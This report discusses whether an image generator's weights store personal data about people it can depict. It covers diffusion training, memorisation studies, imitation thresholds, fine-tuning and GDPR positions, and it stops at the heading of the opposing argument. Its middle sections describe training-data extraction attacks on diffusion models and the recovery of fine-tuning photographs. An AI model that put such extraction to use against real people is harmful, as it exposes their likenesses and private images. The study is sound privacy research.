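# Is a model's ability to reproduce a person's likeness stored personal data?

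## An image model, a person's face and the law on personal data

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces a picture from a written description. A user who types the name of a famous actor will often get a picture of that actor in whatever scene the user describes, and some models can do the same for people who are not famous. Such a picture is a likeness if people who know the person, or a face-recognition system, would take it to be that person. Data protection law, especially in Europe, gives people rights over information about them, but it is unsettled whether those rights extend to a model that can draw someone.

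In a hypothetical case, a violinist in Lyon types her name into a commercial image generator, gets back her own face on a beach she has never visited, and asks the company that built the generator to delete her from it. In a similar real dispute over text, a public figure asked OpenAI to correct or delete false personal information that ChatGPT had generated, and OpenAI refused. When the privacy group noyb filed a complaint, the AI news site The Decoder reported that blocking every request containing the person's name was possible but too cumbersome to be a lasting solution.

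The company in the violinist's case can delete her photographs from the model's training data, and it can delete any finished pictures of her that it has kept. The next user who types her name will still get a new picture, because the ability to draw her lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Her request therefore depends on whether the weights legally hold personal data about her. If they do, the company needs a legal basis for keeping and using them, and her right to erasure can apply to them. If they are anonymous, meaning that nobody could identify her from them by means reasonably likely to be used, the European Union's data protection rules do not apply to them, and she is left with claims about the photographs and the finished pictures.

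That second outcome can hold even if the company collected her photographs unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection regulators, concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that unlawful training should not affect a model's later operation if the model is truly anonymous and running it involves no personal data.

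### How a text-to-image model works

Most image generators of the past few years are diffusion models. Developers train them on very large sets of captioned pictures, usually gathered from the web. One widely used collection, LAION-5B, is an index of more than five billion links to pictures, each with accompanying text. It does not contain the pictures, so developers who train on it have to download them.

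Training then repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The training program takes a picture *x* from the set, picks a noise level *t* at random, and mixes the picture with random noise *ε*:

x(t) = a(t)·x + b(t)·ε, where a(t)² + b(t)² = 1

At low noise levels *a* is close to 1 and the picture is merely grainy; at high levels *b* is close to 1 and almost nothing of the picture is left. The program hands the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption to a neural network, which has to guess the noise. The program measures the error as the squared difference between the guess and the real noise, works out for each weight which small change would have reduced that error, and makes the change. Then it takes the next picture. (In practice most models do all this on a compressed version of the picture, which saves a great deal of computation.)

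To draw a new picture, the generator reverses the process, starting from pure noise and giving the network the user's request, the prompt, in place of a caption. The network estimates what part of the image is noise, the generator subtracts some of it, and they repeat this, often for a few dozen steps, until a clean picture remains. Most systems also have the network make a second estimate without the prompt, then exaggerate the difference between the two so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so the violinist can get a picture of herself on a beach one time and in a kitchen the next.

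Captions link a name to a face. If many training pictures captioned with the violinist's name show the same features, the network predicts the noise better once its weights make that name steer the picture towards those features. How many photographs this takes, and when the result is a near copy of one of them, are empirical questions.

The company never creates a file on her during this process. When training ends, the weights go into the product and the photographs do not. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, was trained on some two billion pictures, and its weights took up about four gigabytes. That is around two bytes a picture, enough for two letters of plain text. The average is a poor guide to any one person, since a photograph that occurs hundreds of times in the training set can leave much more in the weights than one that occurs once. But it is too small for the model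 to be an archive of everything it was shown. Some newer generators build pictures by other methods, but they also keep what they have learned in weights, and the legal question is the same.

### The terms of the GDPR

The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in full *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and calls that person the data subject. Processing includes collecting, storing, altering, consulting, disclosing and erasing data, so a company that merely keeps personal data on a server is processing them. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data and is responsible for the processing. Here, that is the company that trained the generator and runs it. Under Article 3,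 the GDPR applies even to a company outside the Union if it offers its service to people in the Union and the processing relates to that offer.

The definition of personal data contains two conditions, which the EDPB treats separately in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, opened to public consultation in July 2026. The information must relate to a person, and the person must be identified or identifiable. A picture of somebody meets the first condition by its content alone. On the EDPB's reading, to identify somebody is to distinguish them from others in a given context so that one could treat them differently, which does not require a name. In the guidelines' example, a security camera films a street where several people are wearing black suits and several are walking dogs. If only one person is doing both, that description identifies them.

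If either condition fails, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply. The chance of identification need not be zero, but it has to be insignificant in reality. Whether information is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. If a hospital sends an independent research institute excerpts from patient records that do not by themselves identify the patients, the EDPB would judge the institute's copy by what the institute itself could find out. This matters for models because the company that has the training photographs has more information for identifying people than a stranger who has downloaded only the weights.

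A photograph of a face is not automatically biometric data, which is subject to stricter rules. Biometric data result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The template in a face-recognition system is an example.

These definitions are under political review. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. White reported in October, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), that the member states' governments had agreed to defend the existing definition of personal data in the upcoming negotiations.

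A data subject has several rights against a controller. Three of them, from Chapter III, *Rights of the data subject*, bear on the violinist's request:

- Access (Article 15): she can ask whether the company is processing data about her and obtain a copy.
- Objection (Article 21): where the company relies on its legitimate interests or on a public task, she can object on grounds of her own situation, and the company must stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue.
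- Erasure (Article 17): she can have data about her deleted if one of a list of grounds applies, for instance that the processing was unlawful.

The company has one month to tell her what it has done. It can take two more months if the request is complex. As a rule, it cannot charge her.

### Where the personal data may sit

Personal data about the violinist could be in the training set, the weights, or the generator's inputs and outputs.

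There is little argument about the training set, because a photograph of her next to her name is personal data on any reading of Article 4. The EDPB took it as given in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026* (2026), which deal with web scraping for generative AI, that the GDPR applies when a company collects, stores or organises such material from the web. The practical difficulty is finding one person among billions of pictures. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, set out how companies should deal with this in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024). A company does not have to keep people's identities on file just to be able to answer them, but the violinist may supply something that helps it find her, such as a photograph or a username. If it finds her, she can have a copy of the pictures, and the CNIL recommends including their annotations. A company that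 scraped the web should also have kept the addresses of the pages, so that it can tell her where the pictures came from. Correcting the training set improves the next model trained on it but does not change the model already in service.

Inputs and outputs are almost as clearly personal data. Jensen's lecture slides, *Data Subject Rights and Machine Learning Models*, use the example prompt "a photo of Arnold Schwarzenegger", which contains a man's name and is meant to produce a picture of his face. The CNIL treats a generative model's output as personal data whenever it relates to an identifiable person, accurate or not, so it makes no difference that the scene never took place. The status of some outputs is disputed. In 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator about a ChatGPT answer that falsely said a named man had murdered two of his children and included details that resembled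 his real life. The Irish regulator now has the case. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), Meyerdierks and Jansen discussed the case and argued that the status of such output depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. If that carries over to pictures, a photorealistic beach scene would count as personal data more readily than an obvious cartoon, although a cartoon in which her friends recognise her still seems to relate to her.

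A face can also resemble a real person by accident, and the CNIL would assess such coincidences case by case. Similarly, according to Cobiro's compliance notes on generated fashion models, *Generated people and GDPR*, a generated face that looks like no one in particular usually falls outside the GDPR, but a face that people would recognise as a certain individual may fall within it if the model has stayed very close to that individual's training pictures.

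Who is responsible for an output depends on where the likeness came from. Many generators let the user supply a reference photograph with the request. If a user uploads the violinist's portrait and asks for a beach, the face comes from the upload and the weights need not contain anything about her. In the CNIL's view, the user is responsible for personal data that the generator merely derives from the prompt. A private person who does this for purely personal purposes may be outside the GDPR, because Article 2 exempts household activity. The violinist's case is different because she typed only a name. Unless the service looked up her photograph while answering, her face can only have come from the weights.

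There is no such agreement about the weights, though some models are easy cases. The EDPB gave the example of a generative model that a developer has further trained on one individual's voice recordings to mimic that voice. Such a model exists to supply information about that individual, so it cannot be anonymous. A model further trained on one person's photographs to draw that person seems to be the same case. Certain older types of model are easy for another reason. A support vector machine, a method for sorting items into classes, keeps some of its training examples inside the finished model, and the CNIL noted that people's rights can then be applied directly to the model's parameters.

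Nobody built a general image generator to depict the violinist, and no part of it is a copy of her record. The EDPB accepts that models usually contain no records that one could isolate, but it holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters in mathematical form, and that one has to examine each model to know. According to the CNIL, the contribution of any single item of training data is spread thinly over the weights, and a company generally cannot identify the weights that correspond to a particular person. Testing can sometimes show whether the model has learned something about her.

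An example in Jensen's slides illustrates why this is awkward for the legal definition. The number 3 on its own is data with no evident meaning, but "the number of children I have is 3" is information about a person. A single weight, say 0.0173, is like the number on its own. It is an open question whether all the weights together, with her name as the prompt, are like the sentence. Jensen's list of unresolved points includes whether, and when, a model is personal data.

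*Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) proposes settling the question with evidence from the model's outputs. A person can demand erasure from the model only if she demonstrates that it memorised her data and could reveal them. If no prompt yet shows this, she has rights over the training data alone. The rule is workable, but it is the paper's own reading of the GDPR, and it puts the burden of proof on the person with the least access to the model. The CNIL instead recommends that the developer prepare a procedure for querying the model about anyone who makes a request. The violinist already has her picture on the beach, which would give her a good start under either approach.

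### Rights in a likeness outside data protection

Other laws protect a person's face whether or not a model's weights count as personal data. Most European countries recognise a right to one's own image that is independent of the GDPR, as Cobiro points out. In Germany, for example, an act of 1907 forbids distributing or publicly displaying a person's portrait without their consent, with exceptions such as pictures from contemporary history. The nearest equivalent in the United States is the right of publicity, which is mostly state law and is aimed at commercial use of a person's name or likeness.

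Newer statutes deal with generated pictures directly. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate deepfakes published without the consent of the person shown. *If AI Clones Your Face or Voice, What Can You Actually Do?* (2026), a guide on the blog The AI Downside, describes these laws as a patchwork in which ordinary people have much weaker practical remedies than celebrities do.

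Image and publicity rights generally apply to uses of a picture, such as publishing it or selling goods with it. If a hotel chain advertised with the violinist's face on that beach, she could pursue the chain even if every regulator in Europe considered the model anonymous. Data protection law can apply much earlier, because storage alone counts as processing. If the weights contain personal data about her, she has a claim against the company while the model is stored on its servers, before anyone has typed her name.

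## How a model comes to depict a particular person

The picture of the violinist on the beach could have come about in five ways. The generator may have memorised a training photograph of her and reproduced it almost exactly. It may have learned her identity from many training pictures, so that it can draw her in new scenes. Somebody may have given an existing model extra training on pictures of her. A user may have supplied a photograph of her as a reference image with the request. Or the face may resemble hers by chance, or because the request described her closely. Only some of these routes put information about her into the model's weights, and the legal answer for each route depends largely on whether it does.

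| Route | Source of the face | What the weights hold about the person | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised photograph | One training picture, usually repeated many times | Enough to redraw that picture | Different starting noise gives the same picture, and the original is in the training set |
| Learned identity | Many different training pictures | A link between the name and the person's features | The same face appears in new scenes and disappears when the name changes |
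| Fine-tuned model | A few pictures, added after the main training | The same kind of link, made on purpose, often in a separate file | The original model cannot draw the person |
| Reference image | The user's upload | As a rule, nothing | Without the upload the face is gone |
| Chance or description | General knowledge of faces | Nothing specific to the person | The face changes from one attempt to the next |

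### Memorised photographs

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration that an image model can reproduce pictures it was trained on. The researchers began with Stable Diffusion, whose training pictures were public. They searched 160 million of these pictures for near-duplicates by converting each into a list of 512 numbers that summarises its content and comparing the lists. Then they used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures as prompts and generated 500 pictures for each, 175 million in all.

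They then looked for captions that kept producing the same picture whatever the starting noise. If at least ten of the 500 outputs were nearly identical, they treated the result as a probable copy and compared it with the training pictures. Their measure of distance between two pictures *a* and *b*, each made up of *d* numbers, was

ℓ(a, b) = √( Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

which is 0 for identical pictures and can be at most 1. They counted anything up to 0.15 as a copy. By that rule the model had returned 94 training pictures, and when they also went through the thousand likeliest candidates by eye, the total came to 109.

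In 58% of the copies, a recognisable person is the main subject. One copy is of the portrait on the Wikipedia page of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz. The training caption was "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz", but her name alone was enough for the model to reproduce the photograph, at a distance of 0.031 from the original. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on the same scale.

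Only about one in 3,200 of the 350,000 captions produced such a copy, even though the captions came from the pictures most likely to be reproduced. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. Duplicates lead to copying because, when the same photograph comes up hundreds of times in training with the same caption, the network reduces its error by predicting the noise that leads back to exactly that photograph. Afterwards, the caption steers almost any starting noise towards that photograph. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes the same effect and proposes a way to counteract it while the picture is being generated.

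A model can also memorise a picture because it resembles nothing else in the training set. Nasr and colleagues scored each training picture by its average distance from its 1,000 nearest neighbours and tried to extract the most unusual ones. They extracted none of the top 10,000 from Stable Diffusion, but three of the top 500 from Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released. Each of the three occurred only once in the training set. Imagen also copied 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated pictures, a far higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, although part of the gap may arise because a top 1,000 is more heavily duplicated than a top 350,000. The researchers attributed the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller training set. The three outliers are more worrying for private individuals than the 109 duplicates, because few people have a photograph that occurs a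 hundred times on the web, but many have an unusual one that occurs once.

Removing duplicate pictures from the training data only partly prevents copying. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, Nasr and colleagues generated about a million pictures and recovered 1,280 training examples. After removing 5,275 near-duplicates and retraining, they still recovered 986. They expected a larger benefit for models trained on web-scale collections, where copying had been more closely tied to duplication. Some pictures also seem easier to memorise, whichever model is used. A diffusion model and an older type of image generator copied 244 of the same pictures, when about ten would be expected by chance.

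Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training pictures from newer systems too, including some whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. The systems were Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Many of the pictures were what he called template copies, which reproduce most of a training picture but match it only when the parts that differ are masked. A template copy of a portrait that changes only the jacket is still a likeness, but one that keeps the pose and backdrop and changes the face probably is not.

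Most of this research relied on resources that ordinary users lack. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists known captions, access to the training set and several models trained for comparison. However, a user may not need any of these. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) shows that harmless, naturally worded requests through a standard interface can make a model reproduce memorised content.

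Later work has also counted memorised pictures more strictly. Two pictures can look alike for other reasons, such as a common composition, so a researcher needs to know how much resemblance to expect when nothing has been memorised. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) estimates this from 300 control captions, with twelve generated pictures for each. Measured against that baseline, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had memorised 35 of 61 candidate pictures, and none of the controls was wrongly flagged. A simpler baseline would have given a count of 49.

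In the same tests, Realistic Vision 5.1, which was built by training Stable Diffusion further, had memorised 30 of the pictures. Of those, 29 were among the 36 certified as memorised in Stable Diffusion 1.4. This matters for deciding who is responsible for a copy, because a company that adapts someone else's model can take over its memorised photographs, including those of people whose pictures the company never collected.

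### How many pictures a learned identity takes

When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable picture that matched no training picture. The four nearest training pictures were each more than 0.3 away, which is twice the limit for counting as a copy. By their definition the model had not memorised the picture, but they noted that a model's ability to make new, recognisable pictures of someone could still harm that person's privacy.

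Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated what they called the imitation threshold, the smallest number of training pictures of a person from which a model can draw that person recognisably. The direct way to find it is to train the same model repeatedly with more and more pictures of one person, but they estimated that this could cost about ten million dollars for a single well-photographed person. They instead compared different people within existing models.

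The researchers chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, some with no pictures in the training data and others with many thousands. To count each person's pictures, they retrieved up to 100,000 whose captions contained the name and used face recognition to discard those that did not show the person. On average, only 60% of the retrieved pictures did show the person. They then generated 1,000 pictures of each person, using five prompts such as "Close-up headshot of X" with 200 different starting points each, and computed a face-match score, a face-recognition system's measure of how alike two faces are. Finally, they ordered the people by number of training pictures and used a standard statistical procedure to find where the average score jumped. People with few pictures scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply beyond a certain count, which the researchers took as the threshold.

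The journal version, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), added a fourth model, scored each generated face against only the ten most similar training pictures instead of all of them, and reported higher estimates.

| Model | Training set | Celebrities, 2024 estimate | Celebrities, 2025 estimate | Politicians, 2024 estimate | Politicians, 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
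| Latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | – | 626 | – | 449 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION-2B (English) | 364 | 399 | 234 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION-2B (English) | 364 | 371 | 234 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 527 | 617 | 369 | 385 |

So a few hundred pictures were enough, out of hundreds of millions or billions. The exact figures are uncertain, because when the researchers repeated the calculation on random subsets of the celebrities, the estimate of 399 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 had a standard deviation of 85. They think a model needs fewer pictures of politicians because politicians appear alone in about twice as many of their pictures as celebrities do, which makes it easier to connect the name in the caption with the right face.

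The method rests on three assumptions. The first is that people are interchangeable, so a singer with 300 pictures shows what would happen with any other celebrity with 300. The second is that no other factor affects both the number of pictures and the quality of the likeness. The third is that every picture of a person counts equally. Verma and colleagues tested the assumptions and judged that they held, but the exceptions they report cast doubt on the third. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 pictures, well above the threshold, but she is alone in only six of them, and the model draws her badly.

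Other exceptions turned out to be counting errors. The actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 pictures, yet the model drew her fairly well. Captions more often spell her first name "Thandie", and including that spelling added 12,177 pictures. The part of the model that processes prompts treats the two spellings as nearly the same.

Two further checks support the overall findings. Fifteen people rated 100 generated pictures of 40 celebrities for resemblance, and their ratings agreed closely with the automatic scores (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). The threshold correctly predicted whether people would see a likeness in 82.5% of cases. The researchers also trained an existing model further on people it had never seen, and it needed about 250 pictures of each person before it could imitate them. They compared this with the 2024 estimate of 234 for politicians.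 The revised estimates of 284 and 302 are somewhat further from 250, but still similar in size.

Verma and colleagues stress that they estimate the threshold for a group, such as celebrities or politicians, and that their method cannot estimate it for one individual. A developer who finds only 50 photographs of the violinist has reason to doubt that its model learned her face from them, but has not ruled it out. The photographs may be unusually clear, or there may be others labelled with a stage name. The four models are also early ones, which the researchers could study because the training data were public. The researchers do not claim that the numbers apply to larger models.

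### Neither a copy nor a generalisation about faces

A learned identity, unlike a copy, has no single source photograph. If the training set contains 400 pictures of the violinist, the company could delete any one of them, train again and probably get the same result. The new picture may show a pose, a dress and a beach that appear in none of the 400. Comparing it with each training picture, as Nasr and colleagues did, would then find no match.

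The model has learned what human faces look like from everybody's pictures, and it needs that knowledge to draw her at all. But it has also learned that her name goes with her face, which general knowledge of faces cannot supply. An experiment in *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference. The researchers took 1,269 people from the English Wikipedia and made up a similar name for each, so that Jodie Foster became "Jolie Fuster". They then had four image models draw every real and invented name four times and compared the results for the real names with a photograph of the person. For "Jodie Foster" a model drew the actress, while for "Jolie Fuster" it drew a plausible woman who was nobody in particular and who varied more from one picture to the next. The researchers call the second behaviour identity fabrication.

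Both prompts draw on the same general knowledge of faces, and the difference comes from what the model learned to associate with the real name. A comparison model is the same model trained on the same data without one person's records. If the violinist's pictures were left out, it would still draw violinists, women of her age and beaches, but it would draw her from her name only by luck. Nobody retrains a large model to check this for one person, but the further-training experiment by Verma and colleagues comes close to this test, because their model could not draw the new people until it had seen enough pictures of them.

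A likeness also takes much less information than a photograph. The face-recognition system that Alper and colleagues used represents each face by 512 numbers, whatever the lighting, clothes or background. If training ties a similarly compact description to the violinist's name, the model can draw her without keeping any of her photographs. That description generalises, but only across pictures of one woman, and it captures her appearance.

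### Why well-known people are affected most

A model that needs several hundred captioned pictures to learn a person's likeness will mostly learn people who are often pictured and named online. In the English-language LAION collection, Verma and colleagues counted about 362,000 pictures of Donald Trump, 220,000 of Kate Middleton and 90,000 of Johnny Depp, but only three of the jazz singer Samara Joy. Whether a model learns someone depends on how many pictures of them the collection held when it was gathered, and that number can lag well behind their fame.

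A person's fame does not exactly match how often they are photographed. Alper and colleagues measured fame by visits to a person's Wikipedia page and found that all four models produced better likenesses of more famous people. The correlations were between 0.36 and 0.53, so fame accounts for between an eighth and just over a quarter of the variation. For the least famous tenth, the models' pictures were about as uninformative as those for invented names. But with the best-performing model, a statistical test that looked only at the generated pictures could still distinguish the real names of people below the median from invented ones considerably better than chance. Some people who are photographed often also have no Wikipedia page. An amateur athlete with a thousand captioned race photographs might be easier to draw than a minor author who has a page.

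Captions matter as much as pictures, and developers now control them more than they used to. Older models trained on whatever text accompanied a picture on the web. Many developers have since had another AI system write new captions, and their instructions about names affect whom the model can draw. *Z-Image* (2025) reports that the developers of the image model Z-Image gave their captioning system the information that came with each picture so that it would name public figures correctly. Other developers may have done the opposite. Alper and colleagues found that the Flux models of 2024 drew named people much less faithfully than Stable Diffusion XL, from 2023. For the actress Casey Wilson, face-match scores were above 0.37 for the Stable Diffusion XL models and below 0.07 for the Flux models, which drew a generic face. Users have speculated that Flux's developer replaced the captions or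 removed personal names, but this is unconfirmed.

The newer models are thus not uniformly better or worse at drawing real people. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) includes 56 requests to fourteen image models for pictures of the actor Daniel Craig. The models refused 7 requests, and an automatic detector recognised his likeness in the output from 19. It recognised him less often than any other subject in that comparison, which included fictional characters such as Wonder Woman. If the two groups do not overlap, the other 30 requests produced pictures that the detector did not recognise as him. Those failures may reflect training captions that omitted names, later training against drawing celebrities, or a poor likeness. No person checked the detector's results for these pictures, so the figures are approximate.

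The violinist's result is therefore surprising unless she is a soloist with many press photographs. If she plays in a local orchestra and has thirty pictures online, the evidence so far suggests that a general model is unlikely to have learned her likeness, and the company would do well to look for another explanation before concluding anything about its model's weights.

### Video models

A video generator can memorise still pictures, moving scenes or both. In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested several open models with 500 captions from the most duplicated clips in a public set of stock videos. They counted an output as a copy if any frame closely matched a training frame, reasoning that one frame is enough to expose somebody. By that standard, between 3.8% and 20.2% of the outputs were copies, depending on the model.

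Chen and colleagues also found that a video model can reproduce photographs from the training set of the image model it was built on. Developers often build video generators this way, partly because earlier researchers recommended it to reduce the copying of videos, which it does. ModelScope, one of the generators tested, builds on Stable Diffusion. When it was given prompts already known to make Stable Diffusion copy pictures, 15.4% of its outputs matched pictures from Stable Diffusion's training set.

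*VMDT* (2025), a set of trustworthiness tests for video models, found less memorisation. The average similarity between outputs and training material was about 0.24, well below the figure for image models, and there was no sign that the models had learned whole concepts in the way image models learn celebrities' names. The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because a low average can hide a few close copies, which still matter to anyone whose face is in them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, VideoCrafter2 averaged 0.27, but about 4% of its outputs crossed their threshold of 0.4 for a copy. *VidLeaks* (2026) similarly found that video models tend to memorise a few distinctive frames or regions rather than whole sequences.

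Video adds movement to a person's likeness. People can be identified by their gait, so a generator that reproduced someone's way of moving might depict that person even with a different face. Chen and colleagues found matching motion in 19% to 33% of outputs from the text-driven models. Their examples include a waving flag and an aeroplane passing over a road sign. Reproducing a particular person's gait remains possible, but this work has not demonstrated it.

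### Likenesses added after training

A user can add the violinist's face to a model that cannot yet depict her by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of pictures. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes three common methods, which store the new information in different places. DreamBooth adjusts the whole model using three to five photographs and links the person to a made-up label. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, which people can share as a separate file. Textual Inversion leaves the image-generating network unchanged and searches for a new "word", a list of numbers that makes the network draw the person.

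Fine-tuning needs only a handful of pictures of a person, while ordinary training takes hundreds, because fine-tuning repeats the same few pictures until the model gets the face right. In ordinary training, the person's pictures are mixed in with billions of others. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs against such uses, ran DreamBooth on four pictures of each person.

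*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) describes thousands of public models that depict particular individuals. Many of their makers report using as few as 20 pictures, and the sharing site Civitai advises 20 to 30 for a LoRA file made for Flux. According to one video tutorial, a model can be finished in 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Obscurity offers little protection, since most people with a social media account have published at least 20 pictures of themselves.

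In these cases, it is unusually clear where the person's data is. If the violinist's face is in a LoRA file, deleting the file removes it and leaves the original model unchanged. The file may also contain more than the general look of her face. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) examines an attacker who downloads both a fine-tuned model and the original, then tries to recover the pictures used for fine-tuning. People who share such models usually name the original, because the file does not work without it, and some also publish the training captions.

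When a user uploads a reference image, the face comes from that image. The generator converts the image into numbers that, together with the written prompt, guide the drawing of a single picture. The model's weights supply only the general ability to place a given face in a new scene, which the model learned from pictures of other people. Much of the dispute over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, concerned pictures that users had made this way from photographs of real people. The service may keep the upload, and if its operator later trains on it, the next model may contain information about the person.

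An upload can also bring out information already in the weights. Nasr and colleagues blanked out the left half of 100 small pictures and had diffusion models fill it in. Models that had trained on a picture restored it much more accurately than models that had not. If someone uploads half of an old portrait of the violinist and the generator returns the missing half correctly, the upload alone does not explain the result.

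### Chance and description

Alper and colleagues found that when a model is given a name it does not know, it draws a face based on what the name suggests about sex, ethnicity and age. They blended several generated faces for each unfamiliar name, including Mehmet Demir and Gertrude Schwartz, and each blend showed a typical person of the kind the name calls to mind. Many real people are called Mehmet Demir, and a generated face will occasionally resemble one of them, even though the weights hold no information about that man in particular.

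Repeating the request usually exposes such a coincidence, because a face produced by chance changes with the starting noise. The test is weaker for models that produce much the same face every time, as some do after heavy tuning towards attractive pictures or heavy compression for speed. With those models, the same face should also appear under other names, which would not be expected if the model had learned that person's face.

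Shared names cause the reverse problem. Michael Jordan is the name of both a basketball player and a well-known machine-learning researcher, so a picture that looks nothing like the researcher is weak evidence that the model can't draw him. The training data may simply contain more photographs of the player. Adding a profession or an employer to the prompt may be enough to produce a picture of the researcher.

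Descriptions are harder to classify because they can lead to a face in two ways. A user who asks for a woman of about forty with a grey streak, a scar on her chin and a violin may get a face close to a real violinist's because the words narrow down the possibilities. The information about her then came from the user, as it does with a reference image. But a description can also work as a substitute for a name. "The 44th president of the United States" leads to Barack Obama's face only because training connected the phrase with pictures of him. Blocking a name therefore does not show that the face is gone from the weights. If a prompt gives only the violinist's orchestra, instrument and home town, and the model produces her face, her features must have come from the weights.

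## Do a model's weights store personal data? The dispute

When an image generator draws the violinist from her name alone, training must have left something about her in the weights. Regulators, industry groups and scholars disagree about whether this is personal data. They have mostly argued about large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their arguments are also relevant to image generators, though some are weaker when the output is a face.

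### The argument that a model stores no personal data

The data protection authority of Hamburg, Germany (HmbBfDI) made the fullest official case for this view in July 2024. *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, its ten-page discussion paper, argues that a language model contains no personal data, so merely storing one is not processing under the GDPR. The authority limited this claim to the model itself. A chatbot also has a user interface, filters and sometimes a database or web search, and the authority accepted that the chatbot as a whole processes personal data when it answers a question about somebody.

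The argument starts from how a language model handles text. Software cuts every text into short fragments called tokens. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. The fragment "ogen" also appears in "personenbezogen" ("personal", as in "personal data"). The software replaces each fragment with a number, and training adjusts billions of parameters until the model can estimate which fragment is likely to come next. The model learns, for example, that after "Mü", "ller" is often more likely than "he", which would make "Mühe" ("effort"). On the authority's account, only relations of this kind remain from the training texts, and the model does not contain the name "Mia Müller" but generates it anew each time.

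The authority then compared these relations with things that the Court of Justice of the European Union has treated as personal data, such as internet addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. All of them point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. Even a library card number does so for somebody who can look it up in the library's records. The likelihood that "ller" follows "Mü" is a fact about German, not about any individual Mia Müller. The authority concluded that the contents of a model do not relate to a person. If that is correct, they are not personal data, however easily someone could be identified from the model, because the definition requires the information to relate to a person as well as the person to be identifiable.

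One objection is that researchers have made language models repeat personal details from their training data. The HmbBfDI replied that a model can produce a true detail by coincidence, and that an attacker can rule this out only by comparing the output with the training data, which developers rarely publish. Researchers had put the cost of one attack at 200 dollars, but the authority objected that this covered only the 25 million queries and left out the expertise, the hours and the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Deliberately bypassing a developer's safeguards might also break German criminal law. The Court of Justice counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort, so the authority doubted that such attacks are evidence of storage in the legal sense.

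On this view, a person can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. An organisation can keep a model on its own server without regard to data protection law. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, the developer is responsible, and others who use the model are unaffected. The violinist could have the company delete stored pictures of her, and perhaps filter out new ones, but she could not demand a change to the weights. The Danish authority had reached a similar result in 2023 by likening a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only aggregate findings.

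The argument from fragments has a weakness, because a typed sentence can relate to Mia Müller through the arrangement of its letters even though no single letter relates to her. The same is true of the bytes in a digital photograph of a person. The authority answers that the arrangement inside a model reflects general patterns of language. This is convincing for "Mü" and "ller", but much less so when a model correctly completes a named politician's date of birth, because no general pattern of German yields the date.

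Industry groups have put the same view in simpler terms. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, argued that models are not databases, because storing data means keeping them retrievable in their original format, whereas training teaches a model the statistical relations between data. It compared a language model to a pocket calculator, which applies its internal rules to whatever the user types without processing personal data. Bitkom wants people to exercise their rights over the training data before training and over the outputs afterwards, but not over the model itself. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) likewise stated that language models store no data, in an entry in the German parliament's lobby register titled *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen verhältnismäßig und risikobasiert umsetzen* (2025).

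The calculator is a poor comparison for a model that can reproduce facts about people. The rules of arithmetic don't depend on who has lived or what they looked like, and typing a name into a calculator produces nothing. Bitkom's own conditions for an anonymous model are stricter than the comparison suggests. The developer must not have designed the model to reproduce personal data, it must not be possible to identify a person by reasonable means, and the model must not output stable personal content, explicitly or implicitly. An image generator that draws the same recognisable woman whenever somebody types her name outputs stable personal content, so it seems to fail Bitkom's test for her.

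### The argument that it does

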